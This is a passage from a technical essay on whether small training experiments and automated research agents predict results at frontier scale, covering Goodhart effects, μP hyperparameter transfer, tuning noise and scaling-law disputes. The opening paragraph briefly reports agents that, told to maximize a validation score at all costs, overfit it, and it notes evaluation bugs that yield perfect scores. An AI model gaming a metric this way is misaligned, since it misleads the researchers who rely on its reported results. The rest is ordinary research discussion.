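There is also evidence that research agents overfit less than one might fear. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents develop models on eight datasets using repeated feedback from the same validation data. They then gave a fresh agent a very short description of the winning recipe. In the language-modeling task, a 16-token description was enough for the fresh agent to match the original on unseen data, so the recipe can't have depended on many chance features of the validation set. But when they gave agents direct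 access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the validation result at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) found that noisy evaluation explained another apparent case of overfitting. When their agents scored their own work on changing splits of the data, their percentile rank in machine learning competitions stalled, at 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With a fixed test that the agents couldn't see, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Both studies are encouraging for anyone running such a loop, but they checked results only on new data at the same scale.

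### Testing the model's assumptions

Real scores are not exactly normally distributed. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and got results that were often similar and sometimes different in predictable ways. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) proves more generally that if a company always selects the same share of candidates, adding noise to the scores never improves the true values of those it selects, whatever the distribution. So the direction of the effect holds for any distribution, but figures such as "0.1 in r for ten times the candidates" assume a normal one.

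The harm from selecting on a weak proxy depends above all on how common extreme values are, both in the ideas' true value and in the proxy's error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the proxy as the sum of the two. If true value produces more of the extremes, a very high score usually means a very good idea, and optimizing the proxy remains useful. If error produces more, the top scores are mostly mistakes, and selecting harder on the proxy can become useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error is unrelated to true value. It finds that dropping the assumption changes little if extremes are rare in both, but it constructs a case with extreme errors in which over-optimization occurs.

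In AI research, a few ideas may be worth far more than the rest, which would make a large search more valuable than the table suggests. But software also produces extreme errors. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe evaluation bugs that gave perfect scores regardless of the data, and any search that keeps the top-scoring result will keep one produced by such a bug.

The model also assumes a straight-line relationship, in which the proxy is as informative among the best candidates as among the worst. Suppose half of all edits break the training run, and the proxy catches every one, but its scores are unrelated to quality among the edits that work. If the broken edits all score four standard deviations below the average working edit on both measures, r across all edits is 0.89. Yet the top scorer is no better on average than a working edit picked at random. A lab needs to know r among the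 ideas it might adopt, which can be much lower than r across all edits.

Finally, candidates are rarely independent. An agent that produces 10,000 edits may be producing many versions of a few ideas. If the proxy scores of every pair of edits correlate at 0.5 because the edits share an origin, the expected best score falls from 3.85 to 2.72, which a lab could expect from fewer than 200 unrelated edits.

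### When cheap volume wins

Large searches with cheap tests can still be worthwhile. If a test costs a hundredth as much, a lab can try 10,000 ideas instead of 100 on the same budget. In the simple model, the larger search does better as long as the cheap test keeps about 65% of the expensive test's predictive validity. If the expensive test has a validity of 0.8, a cheap test with a validity of 0.55 is good enough, while one at 0.5 falls slightly short.

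The same arithmetic can be used to decide whether to repeat runs or test more ideas. For the proxy with a noise-free correlation of 0.6 and a budget of 10,000 runs, the better choice depends on how strongly repeated runs of the same idea correlate. If they correlate at 0.5, testing 2,500 ideas four times each gives an expected true value of 1.88, against 1.63 for testing 10,000 ideas once. If they correlate at 0.9, testing 10,000 ideas once is better, with an expected true value of 2.19 against 2.07.

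Some experiments with language model agents favor testing more candidates over evaluating each one more precisely. *RoboPhD* (2026) gave two optimizers a fixed budget of 1,500 evaluations. Halving the number of validation examples let one of them, GEPA, explore about 13 candidates instead of 7, and test scores improved in all eight comparisons. Hu and Tang also ran GEPA, which found 91 candidate programs with 16 validation questions and 9 with 256. The real gains were about the same, although scores on the smaller set greatly exaggerated them.

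Testing many ideas on a weak proxy helps most when the best ones are then retested on a better proxy. Suppose a lab tries 10,000 edits on a proxy with r = 0.5 and retests the best 100 on a proxy with r = 0.8, and the two proxies' errors are unrelated. The expected true value of the final winner is about 3.0. Testing 100 random edits on the better proxy alone gives 2.01, and testing all 10,000 on it gives 3.08. Screening with the weak proxy therefore gives nearly the same result as testing every edit on the better one, with one hundredth as many tests on the better proxy. The first screen may not need a training run. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), a model ranked ideas before they were run, and agents that ran only the preferred ones got better results from the same budget.

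A second test helps only if it adds information that the first did not provide, however. Hu and Tang split their question set in two, chose a winner on one half and confirmed it on the other, but this did no better than keeping the top scorer on the full set. The second half was no better a test than the first, and each half had fewer questions. Scannell and Bosley found that a second test can even lower the chance that a selected candidate is good, if its results correlate strongly with the first test's but only weakly with true value. Tests on two small models of nearly the same size could easily have this problem.

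## How tuned settings are carried from small models to large ones

A small model can also mislead because the settings that suit it are often wrong for a large one. With a badly chosen learning rate, a large model may learn slowly or diverge, meaning its loss shoots up and doesn't recover. If a lab tests a good idea under those conditions, the idea will look worthless. The lab can use hyperparameter transfer to avoid this without a compute-intensive search at full size. It tunes the settings on a small model, rescales them by a rule, and uses them on the large model without further tuning.

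### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A model's width is how many numbers, called activations, each layer passes to the next for every token. Under the standard rules, developers give each layer random starting weights of a suitable size and use one learning rate for the whole model. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, this way. The best learning rate fell from 0.003 at width 256 to 0.001 at width 512 and 0.0003 at width 1,024. Using the best rate for width 256 at width 1,024 would therefore have set it ten times too high.

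The drift comes from the way a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the output) combines its inputs. Each of its outputs is a weighted sum of n activations, where n is the width:

h_i = W_i1 x_1 + W_i2 x_2 + … + W_in x_n

Before training, the weights are random, so the positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Weights with a typical size of 1/√n therefore keep h_i about the same size at every width.

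Training updates don't cancel in this way. Most developers use an optimizer called Adam, or its variant AdamW. Adam looks at each weight's gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight increased, and moves the weight by roughly the learning rate η in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the gradient hardly matters, because Adam divides it by its own recent average size. The gradient for the weight W_ij is g_i x_j, where g_i is the gradient for the output h_i. The weight therefore changes by about −η times the sign of g_i x_j. Multiplying each change by its activation and adding them up gives:

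change in h_i ≈ −η × sign(g_i) × (|x_1| + |x_2| + … + |x_n|)

All n terms now change the output in the same direction, so the total change grows in proportion to n. In a model 32 times as wide, the same learning rate changes the layer's outputs 32 times as much at each step. To keep the change constant across widths, the learning rate has to fall as 1/n.

This calculation covers one step on one piece of text and the effect on that same text. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain why it works more generally in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. Activations for two different texts have enough in common that their overlap also grows in proportion to n, and one step is enough to find how the learning rate should scale with width.

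### The maximal update rules

Dividing the learning rate by n throughout the model would slow the embedding layer too much. This layer looks up a list of n numbers for each token and doesn't add up n terms, so its outputs change by about η per step at any width. If its learning rate fell as 1/n, it would hardly learn anything in a very wide model. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes the extreme case, a "lazy" network whose internal representations barely move during training.

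The maximal update parametrization, or μP, gives each kind of layer its own rule, so that every layer's outputs change by about the same amount per step at any width. These are the rules for Adam, with an example in which the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.01:

| Layer | Variance of starting weights | Learning rate | Example at width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | constant | constant | 0.01 |
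| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | 0.0003125 |
| Output | 1/n² | 1/n | 0.0003125 |

A width of 8,192 is 32 times a width of 256, so the small model's setting of 0.01 becomes 0.01 divided by 32, or 0.0003125, in the large model. The rules give only these ratios, so the lab still has to find the 0.01 by trial and error on the small model.

μP starts the output layer with smaller weights than the standard rules, which use a variance of 1/n. It does this because the activations that reach this layer shift during training in directions that line up with its weights, so the terms in its sums stop canceling too. Attention, the part of a Transformer that compares each token with earlier ones, multiplies two lists of d numbers term by term and adds up the results. The standard rule divides this sum by √d, while μP divides it by d because the two lists also become aligned.

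### The first large demonstration

Greg Yang and Edward Hu first derived μP for a simpler optimizer than Adam. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Yang, Hu and colleagues, extended it to Adam and tested whether tuning a small model could replace tuning a large one. In one experiment, they tuned a translation model with 40 million parameters using a fixed amount of compute, enough for five tries on the full model or 64 on a copy a quarter as wide. Across 25 repeats of each search, the median translation score was 35.33 with settings from the small copy and 35.00 with settings from the full model. When they carried settings over from the small copy under the standard rules instead of μP, the full model diverged.

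The largest test used a 6.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Yang and colleagues searched for settings on a 40-million-parameter model, using 7% of the compute needed to pretrain the large one. With those settings, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 when they retrained it with OpenAI's original settings. On a range of benchmarks, it was comparable to the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

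This comparison had two flaws. The retrained model used a different form of attention by mistake, and the μP model ran at higher numerical precision because it had kept diverging. The test shows that transferred settings can work on a model 168 times as large, but not how much of the improvement came from the settings. The results for BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters, don't have these problems. The team tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, using about as much compute as one full training run, and lowered BERT-large's test loss from 1.731 with the published settings to 1.683.

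Yang and colleagues also found that the small model generally needs a width of at least 256, four layers and 5,000 training steps for its settings to transfer. A five-minute run would have to complete almost 17 steps a second to reach 5,000. The method doesn't work for some settings, such as dropout and weight decay, which limit overfitting. Their values need to change with the amount of data, and the method adjusts only for width.

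### Depth, batch size, training length and separate modules

μP originally covered only width, but developers also make models deeper. Each block of a Transformer adds its output to a running total, so a model with more blocks adds more terms. The usual remedy is to multiply each block's output by 1/L^α, where L is the number of blocks and α is between 0.5 and 1. *Don't be lazy* (2025), by Dey and colleagues, compared the two ends of this range in models with 2 to 128 layers. Settings transferred better with α = 1, and the models trained faster.

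In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple found that both values worked in their slightly corrected version of the rules. They also added rules for batch size (how many tokens the model processes before each update) and training length. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so the model can safely make larger updates. If the batch grows by a factor of k and the amount of data stays the same, the learning rate should rise by a factor of √k. If the batch stays the same and the model trains for k times as many updates, the learning rate should fall by a factor of √k, so a run with 16 times as many updates would use a quarter of the learning rate. If the lab instead trains on 16 times the data by making each batch 16 times larger, the two effects cancel and the learning rate stays the same.

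The Apple team then asked whether different parts of a model should have different settings. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay and several other settings separately for 13 types of module, such as the attention weights and the embedding. This would have taken far too much compute on a large model, so they used one with 50 million parameters, trained on 1.6 billion tokens. At that size, a model with the best shared settings had to train 2.3 times as long to match one with separate settings.

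Mlodozeniec and colleagues carried both sets of settings, without further tuning, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens, which takes 420 times the compute. The separate settings still gave a 27% speed-up. A figure in the same paper gives the speed-up as 1.32 times, at about 600 times the compute. This is impressive, since nobody had searched for settings near that scale, but most of the original advantage was gone. They don't know whether the transfer rules were slightly off or whether separate settings matter less in large models.

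### Why tuning on a small model works

Yang and colleagues pointed out that useful transfer is puzzling. The small model has to be large enough that its best settings match those of the large model, but small enough that its loss is still clearly worse, since otherwise there would be no reason to train the large one. So the best settings have to stop changing with width well before the loss does, and μP doesn't explain why they would.

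*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) turns this into a precise condition by comparing a model of width n with an infinitely wide one. Let a_n be the difference between their best losses, b_n the difference between their best settings, and c_n the extra loss from training the infinitely wide model with the best settings for width n. Loss is roughly quadratic in the settings near its minimum, so c_n is proportional to the square of b_n. Transfer is "fast" if c_n shrinks faster than a_n. If a_n falls as n^(−α) and b_n falls as n^(−β), this happens when β is greater than α/2. (This α is unrelated to the one in the depth rule.) If both exponents are 1, making the small model four times as wide cuts a_n to a quarter and c_n to a sixteenth.

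Ghosh and colleagues proved that the same condition determines whether a lab with a large compute budget does better by tuning a small model than by tuning the large one directly. They also showed that μP doesn't guarantee that this condition holds. In an artificial learning task under μP, the best learning rate shifted abruptly at width 8,192, and the value that had been best in narrower networks was clearly worse beyond that point. Tests on only the narrower networks would not have predicted the shift.

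Language models seem to avoid this problem because of how they learn. Ghosh and colleagues split each update into the few directions that lowered the loss most and a remainder of many weaker ones. The strong directions accounted for most of the improvement and contributed about the same amount at every width, so they largely determined the best learning rate. Wider models gained more from the weaker directions, but these hardly affected the best learning rate. The pattern was less clear with Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads its progress over many more directions, so transfer may be less dependable with it.

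### How much of μP is necessary

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) proposes three measures of how well a set of rules transfers. The first is how accurately a simple formula describes the loss across widths and learning rates. The second is whether a mistake in the learning rate raises the loss more or less as the model gets wider. The third is how much higher a very wide model's loss is than the lowest loss any of the rule sets achieves. A lab needs all three, because a set of rules could make the loss very predictable and still produce a worse model.

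They used these measures to find out which parts of μP matter. In their version, the standard rules already reduce every layer's learning rate as 1/n, which is right for the hidden layers but makes the embedding learn too slowly. μP differs from these rules in four ways, and they trained models with all 16 combinations of these differences, at widths from 128 to 2,048. The standard rules did about as well as μP on the second and third measures. On the first, their error was about three times as large as μP's, because training was often unstable near the best learning rate.

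When Kalra and Barkeshli changed the standard rules only by keeping the embedding layer's learning rate constant, as μP does, the rules nearly matched μP on all three measures. When they lowered the embedding layer's learning rate in μP, the instability came back. A lab that uses AdamW might therefore get most of the benefit of μP by correcting a single learning rate. However, the models had at most about a billion parameters, and the experiment used one dataset and one run per configuration.

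### Fitting a formula instead

A lab can also do without theory, measure the best learning rate at several scales, and fit a formula to the results. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this with models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 120 billion tokens at up to seven learning rates. For each model size and amount of data, they fitted a parabola to the losses to find the lowest point, and they extrapolated the loss curves to estimate what would happen with more data. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, they got:

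best learning rate = 38.46 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

According to this formula, a model with ten times the parameters needs about 60% of the learning rate, and one that trains on ten times the data needs about 45%.

The team then compared the formula with an extended version of μP on two larger models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula's learning rate gave better test results for both models. After a final stage of training on higher-quality data, the smaller model scored 43.5% with the formula and 42.2% with μP on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On a Chinese equivalent, it scored 42.8% with the formula and 40.6% with μP.

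Zhou and colleagues think that newer architectures have made μP less necessary. Their models use a step called QK-norm, which keeps the numbers that go into attention at a steady size. Under the standard rules, these models showed none of the runaway growth that μP is meant to prevent, but the growth appeared when the team left QK-norm out of the calculation. They also tuned the embedding and three other parts of the model separately and gained almost nothing. This is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result, though a model that is already stable may not need a fast-learning embedding layer as much.

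Other recent evidence favors μP. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports that with μP, the best learning rate for a model with 240 million parameters was also the best for a model eight times as wide, with 8 billion parameters, while under the standard rules it changed with width. But Zhou and colleagues asked a different question, and μP can keep the best learning rate unchanged and still produce a worse model than another method.

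Fitted formulas can be inaccurate. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) tested its formulas on a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit, and the predictions were off by an average of 37% for the learning rate and 22% for the batch size. Published formulas also disagree with theory. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) compares four studies, which suggest that the best learning rate rises with the amount of data if the batch size grows too, but the paper's own theory predicts that it falls.

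An error of 37% in the learning rate may raise the loss only slightly, because the loss curve is fairly flat near its minimum. But even a slight rise can matter, because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, which is as large as many of the gains that researchers are trying to measure.

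### Where transfer is less reliable

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The usual version of AdamW does this by multiplying each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. When μP divides the learning rate by 32, it therefore weakens the decay by a factor of 32 as well. "Independent" weight decay instead multiplies each weight by 1 − λ, whatever the learning rate. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson et al., 2025) reports that, for a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred well with independent weight decay but poorly with the usual version.

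Researchers don't agree on how weight decay (λ) should change with scale. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three published rules. One reduces λ as the dataset grows, another as the dataset and the model grow, and the third as the model gets wider. None covers training several times on the same data, and all three conflict with experiments in which larger models did better with more weight decay.

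Another weakness of μP is that its theory assumes the number of training steps stays fixed as the model gets wider, while developers usually train larger models on more data. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so a lab that keeps the batch size and the ratio of data to parameters constant will train for about four times as many steps. In experiments of this kind, Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate at width 256 was still nearly the best at width 2,048. They also cite a larger study in which the rate chosen using μP was considerably too high, and recommend more careful measurements if the width grows more than tenfold. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) describes longer training as a major challenge for transfer, and studies when transfer still works in very simple networks.

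The learning rate also changes during a run, and the best way to change it depends on how long the run is. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried 4,842 schedules at five training lengths. The best schedule for a shorter run was never the first part of the best schedule for a longer one, so a lab can't get the best schedule for a long run by tuning a short run and then continuing it.

New architectures may need new scaling rules, and theory doesn't always predict which ones will work. Seo and colleagues studied hybrids that combine Transformer blocks with state-space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. The theory behind μP doesn't cover state-space models. The hybrids also failed the standard check that μP has been applied correctly, which measures whether activations stay the same size as width increases. Yet the original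 μP rules worked almost perfectly at widths from 256 to 2,048 and depths from 4 to 32. Rules that other researchers had derived for state-space models did worse, probably because the derivation assumed conditions that practical models don't meet.

Seo and colleagues report a transfer gap of 0.0% in many cases, but in most of their searches they tested learning rates about a factor of three apart. A gap of 0.0% therefore means only that the same value on a coarse grid was best at both sizes. They tested the rules on models of up to 1.24 billion parameters, on a full-length run, and with several random seeds, but never all three in the same experiment. The learning rate didn't transfer with Muon under its own recommended scaling.

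### Transferring settings and transferring advantages

When tuned settings transfer badly to larger models, a lasting improvement can look temporary. Qiu and colleagues studied Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, three optimizers that adjust each matrix of weights as a whole instead of adjusting every weight separately. Earlier studies had disagreed about them. One found Muon twice as efficient as AdamW at up to 1.5 billion parameters, while another found an advantage of at most 1.4 times, which fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

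Qiu and colleagues carefully tuned three optimizers, including Muon, on a model with 190 million parameters, then scaled up to 1.4 billion. When they rescaled the learning rate by μP and reduced independent weight decay as 1/n, all three stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size. When they kept the learning rate and weight decay constant, the advantage quickly vanished. Scaling Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW reduced its advantage to less than 1.1 times at the largest size. A lab that had used either of the worse rules would have concluded that Muon didn't scale, when its settings were the problem.

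Good transfer of settings does not ensure that an advantage seen in small models will last in larger ones. Qiu and colleagues showed that the 1.4-fold gain held up by training both the new optimizers and AdamW at several sizes and measuring the difference. The transfer rules made that comparison fair but didn't determine its result. The limitation is explicit in Ghosh and colleagues' theory, which holds the architecture, optimizer and dataset fixed and changes only the width and the settings, so it does not predict whether one recipe will still beat another in a larger model.

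Suppose a new recipe starts with 5% less reducible loss (the part of the loss that more compute can remove) than the old one. Each time compute rises tenfold, the old recipe's reducible loss falls by 10% and the new one's by 8%. The new recipe will still be slightly ahead at 100 times the compute but behind at 1,000 times, even if both have perfect settings at every scale. The Apple experiment shows a milder version of this, with the benefit of separate settings shrinking from 2.3 times to about 1.3 times.

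Hyperparameter transfer removes one common reason good ideas fail in large models. But an automated researcher usually changes the training recipe itself, and a new optimizer or architecture may need transfer rules that nobody has worked out yet. Forecasters therefore can't treat progress on hyperparameter transfer as evidence that small-scale discoveries will work at the frontier.

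## How poor tuning makes small experiments misleading

Hyperparameter transfer starts with finding settings that suit the small model, but researchers often don't search thoroughly enough. Lourie and colleagues argue that poor tuning is the main reason small experiments seem unreliable. A survey by Margaret Li and colleagues warned against scaling laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer. Lourie and colleagues found accurate laws in models as small as 4 million parameters, but only after trying hundreds of settings at each size.

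### How much tuning a small model needs

They trained models of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, on the same collection of educational web pages. For each run they drew seven settings, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, at random from wide ranges. Each size up to 34 million parameters got more than 800 runs, and the 268-million-parameter model got 64. They fitted the scaling law to the lowest losses from the models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions at 268 million.

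They then repeated the fit with smaller searches. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible, and with 16 the losses were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

Other choices made the law more accurate but weren't needed to detect it. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable results. Tuning separately for each amount of data halved the squared error at the test size, and lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut it by 98%. With these refinements, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character. However, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) had already found in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* that careful tuning and repeated runs use up part of the compute that small models save.

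### Why small models are harder to tune

Good configurations are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of finding such a configuration at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger one. Reaching 73% at the smaller size takes 16 tries.

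How quickly more tries help depends on what Lourie and colleagues call the effective number of hyperparameters. A model may have seven settings, but if only one or two combinations of them affect the loss much near the optimum, the search has only one or two things to get right. They estimated this number from the spread of losses and found that it fell from about two in the smallest models to one in larger ones. If γ is the effective number and M is the number of tries, the expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks roughly as:

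gap ∝ M^(−2/γ)

This ignores random differences between runs. Doubling the number of tries cuts the gap to a quarter if γ is 1, but only to half if γ is 2. In their example, a search that needs 100 tries with two effective hyperparameters needs about 14 with one and 858 with three.

An earlier result seems to contradict this. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate. They trained every model for the same number of steps and measured how far the loss was above its best value, averaged over learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. A few failed runs at high learning rates can dominate that average. Lourie and colleagues instead counted how many configurations came close to the best. Both results could hold if larger models have more good settings but also fail more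 badly outside them, though this is only a conjecture.

### When tuning luck looks like a better method

Suppose a researcher compares two equally good methods on a 4-million-parameter model by trying random configurations for each and comparing the best results. We can use Lourie and colleagues' figures to estimate how far apart the methods will seem by luck alone. The average difference is about 0.07 bits per character with 16 tries each, 0.02 with 64, and 0.005 with 256. These estimates assume two effective hyperparameters, in which case losses are spread evenly near the optimum. A researcher who tries 16 configurations per method could easily mistake a difference of 0.05 that is due to luck for progress.

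Giving both methods the same configurations removes some of this luck, but the winner may then be the method that those settings happen to suit. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on the web dataset DCLM and on a version with more duplicate text removed. DCLM gave better results at one commonly used learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate that is also common.

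A loop like Karpathy's usually tests each edit once, with settings left over from earlier edits. A good edit can score badly because it needs a different learning rate. The agent can also edit the settings themselves, and better tuning may improve the small model but help much less on a large one that was easier to tune. Trying 256 configurations for each of two methods would take 512 five-minute runs, or about 43 hours, and cost about $100 at the rental price given earlier. That is affordable for one comparison, but the loop would usually make only one run to test an edit.

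### The Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreement

The best-known error of this kind concerned how to divide compute between parameters and data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the best amount of data as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

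The largest models of the next two years fit this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and data should both grow roughly as C^0.5, where C is training compute. If compute grows a thousandfold, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent makes the model 155 times as large, while Hoffmann and colleagues' makes it 32 times as large.

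Their result became a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two and Gopher about one. To test the result, Hoffmann and colleagues spent Gopher's compute budget on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. Developers had therefore spent years training models that were too large for their data, which made them both worse than they could have been and more expensive to run. (Many developers now go well beyond 20 tokens per parameter on purpose, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, because small models are cheaper to run.)

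Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the error by reproducing the original setup with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and correcting one choice at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' original | 0.84 |
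| Also counting the output layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also tuning the optimizer and batch size for each model size | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the model's final activations into a probability for every possible token. Leaving it out of the count understated compute by about 10% in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues also gave every model a 3,000-step warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero, so small models needed extra data just to get past it. They used the same large batch size for most runs, so the best small runs had only a few hundred updates.

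All of these choices distorted the small runs most, so they changed the slope of the trend as well as its height. About three fifths of the correction in the table came from training settings and the rest from counting compute properly. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed more of the difference to counting. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' law, left out the embedding parameters, and calculated that a study of small models would have found an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Part of the disagreement is about which exponent to explain, because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88 and then adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for the batch size.

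Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning rate schedule, which was too long for most of the runs. When Porian and colleagues corrected the schedule, the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57.

The mistaken trend looked very precise in the reproduction, where a straight line on logarithmic axes fitted the best model sizes with an R² of 0.999 (1 is a perfect fit). The losses were a better warning sign, because the curve fitted to them extrapolated well only after tuning. The tuning search took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/2,800 of the compute used to train Gopher.

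Porian and colleagues' results also support the claim that tuning matters most in small models. Shortening the warmup and tuning the other settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.7 bits per token at low compute, but neither made much difference at higher compute.

### Where to put the normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues then tested their approach on where to place a Transformer's normalization layers, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. These layers keep the model's activations at a steady size. The original 2017 design, post-norm, normalizes the running total after each block adds its output. Pre-norm, now standard, normalizes only the input to each block. A 2019 study had favored pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plenty of data.

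The post-norm search covered 511 configurations at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million. The pre-norm search covered 128 at each size. The two searches together took about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion parameters. Post-norm was harder to tune at every size, and many of its runs clustered around a worse loss even in the largest models. Pre-norm also scaled better over the range tested, which matches the field's eventual choice.

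Beyond that range, the answer depended on whether both designs were assumed to approach the same irreducible error. If they do, pre-norm stays ahead, but if each has its own, the fitted curves cross and post-norm eventually does better. Lourie and colleagues prefer pre-norm because it performs better where they have data and is easier to tune. That is sensible, but they already knew the accepted answer, so their choice is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about an open question.

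### Why a real law can still predict badly

The curves can cross because small models provide little information about the irreducible error, the loss at which a curve levels off. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but leveled off at very different losses. At large enough scales, the difference between two extrapolated laws therefore depends mostly on two poor estimates of irreducible error.

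Small errors also grow as predictions extend further beyond the measured sizes. Suppose the irreducible error is known and a researcher fits a straight line, on logarithmic axes, to the remaining loss at four model sizes, each twice as large as the last. When the researcher predicts the loss at the next doubling, an error at the largest of the four sizes carries over in full, and an error at the smallest carries over at half its size in the opposite direction. Extending Lourie and colleagues' formula to ten doublings, from 34 million to about 35 billion parameters, gives multipliers of 3.7 for the largest size and −3.2 for the smallest.

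The minus sign means that poor tuning can make a method look as if it scales well. If the smallest model's reducible loss is 1% too high because nobody found good settings, the line becomes too steep, and the predicted loss at 35 billion parameters is about 3% too low. A design that is hard to tune in small models, such as post-norm, could seem to overtake its rival for this reason alone, though Lourie and colleagues don't show that this happened.

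### How far the optimistic result reaches

Lourie and colleagues make a good case that some failures of small experiments are failures of tuning. But their largest test model has only eight times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit their scaling law. Its training runs took roughly 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 36 million times higher. The law's accuracy at 268 million parameters is therefore little evidence about how a comparison would turn out at Grok 4's scale.

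Not every search needs 256 configurations. Lourie and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, and a researcher who starts near good values should need fewer tries. But new methods often have no known good values, so they may need a wide search most. Lourie and colleagues also caution that the effective number of hyperparameters might change differently with scale under other rules for setting hyperparameters, such as μP.

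Their method is for comparing models trained on the same data. They judge models by pretraining loss, and they expect loss to track a model's abilities only if the data stays fixed. The method therefore leaves out much of what AI companies test on small models, such as how to filter web pages or mix different sources.

For comparing datasets, Wang and colleagues found a remedy that takes less compute than a large search. They trained the small model at a learning rate about 30 times lower than usual, which makes it learn poorly but reduces the effects that had reversed the rankings. The small model's ranking of 23 datasets then had a correlation above 0.95 with that of a 1-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. However, a forecaster needs to know the size of the gain, which a ranking doesn't give.

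## Which innovations gain and which lose value as compute grows

Even a well-tuned comparison gives the correct gain only at the scale where it was run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) therefore treats compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C).

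### Deriving the gain from two scaling curves

Suppose two methods have the same irreducible loss, and the rest of their loss falls as a power law in compute. The reducible loss is aC^(−α) for the old method and a′C^(−α′) for the new one. The new method matches the old one when:

a′ × (C/f(C))^(−α′) = a × C^(−α)

Solving for f(C) gives:

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

The first factor is a constant. The second changes with compute, and only the two exponents determine its direction, which gives three classes of innovation:

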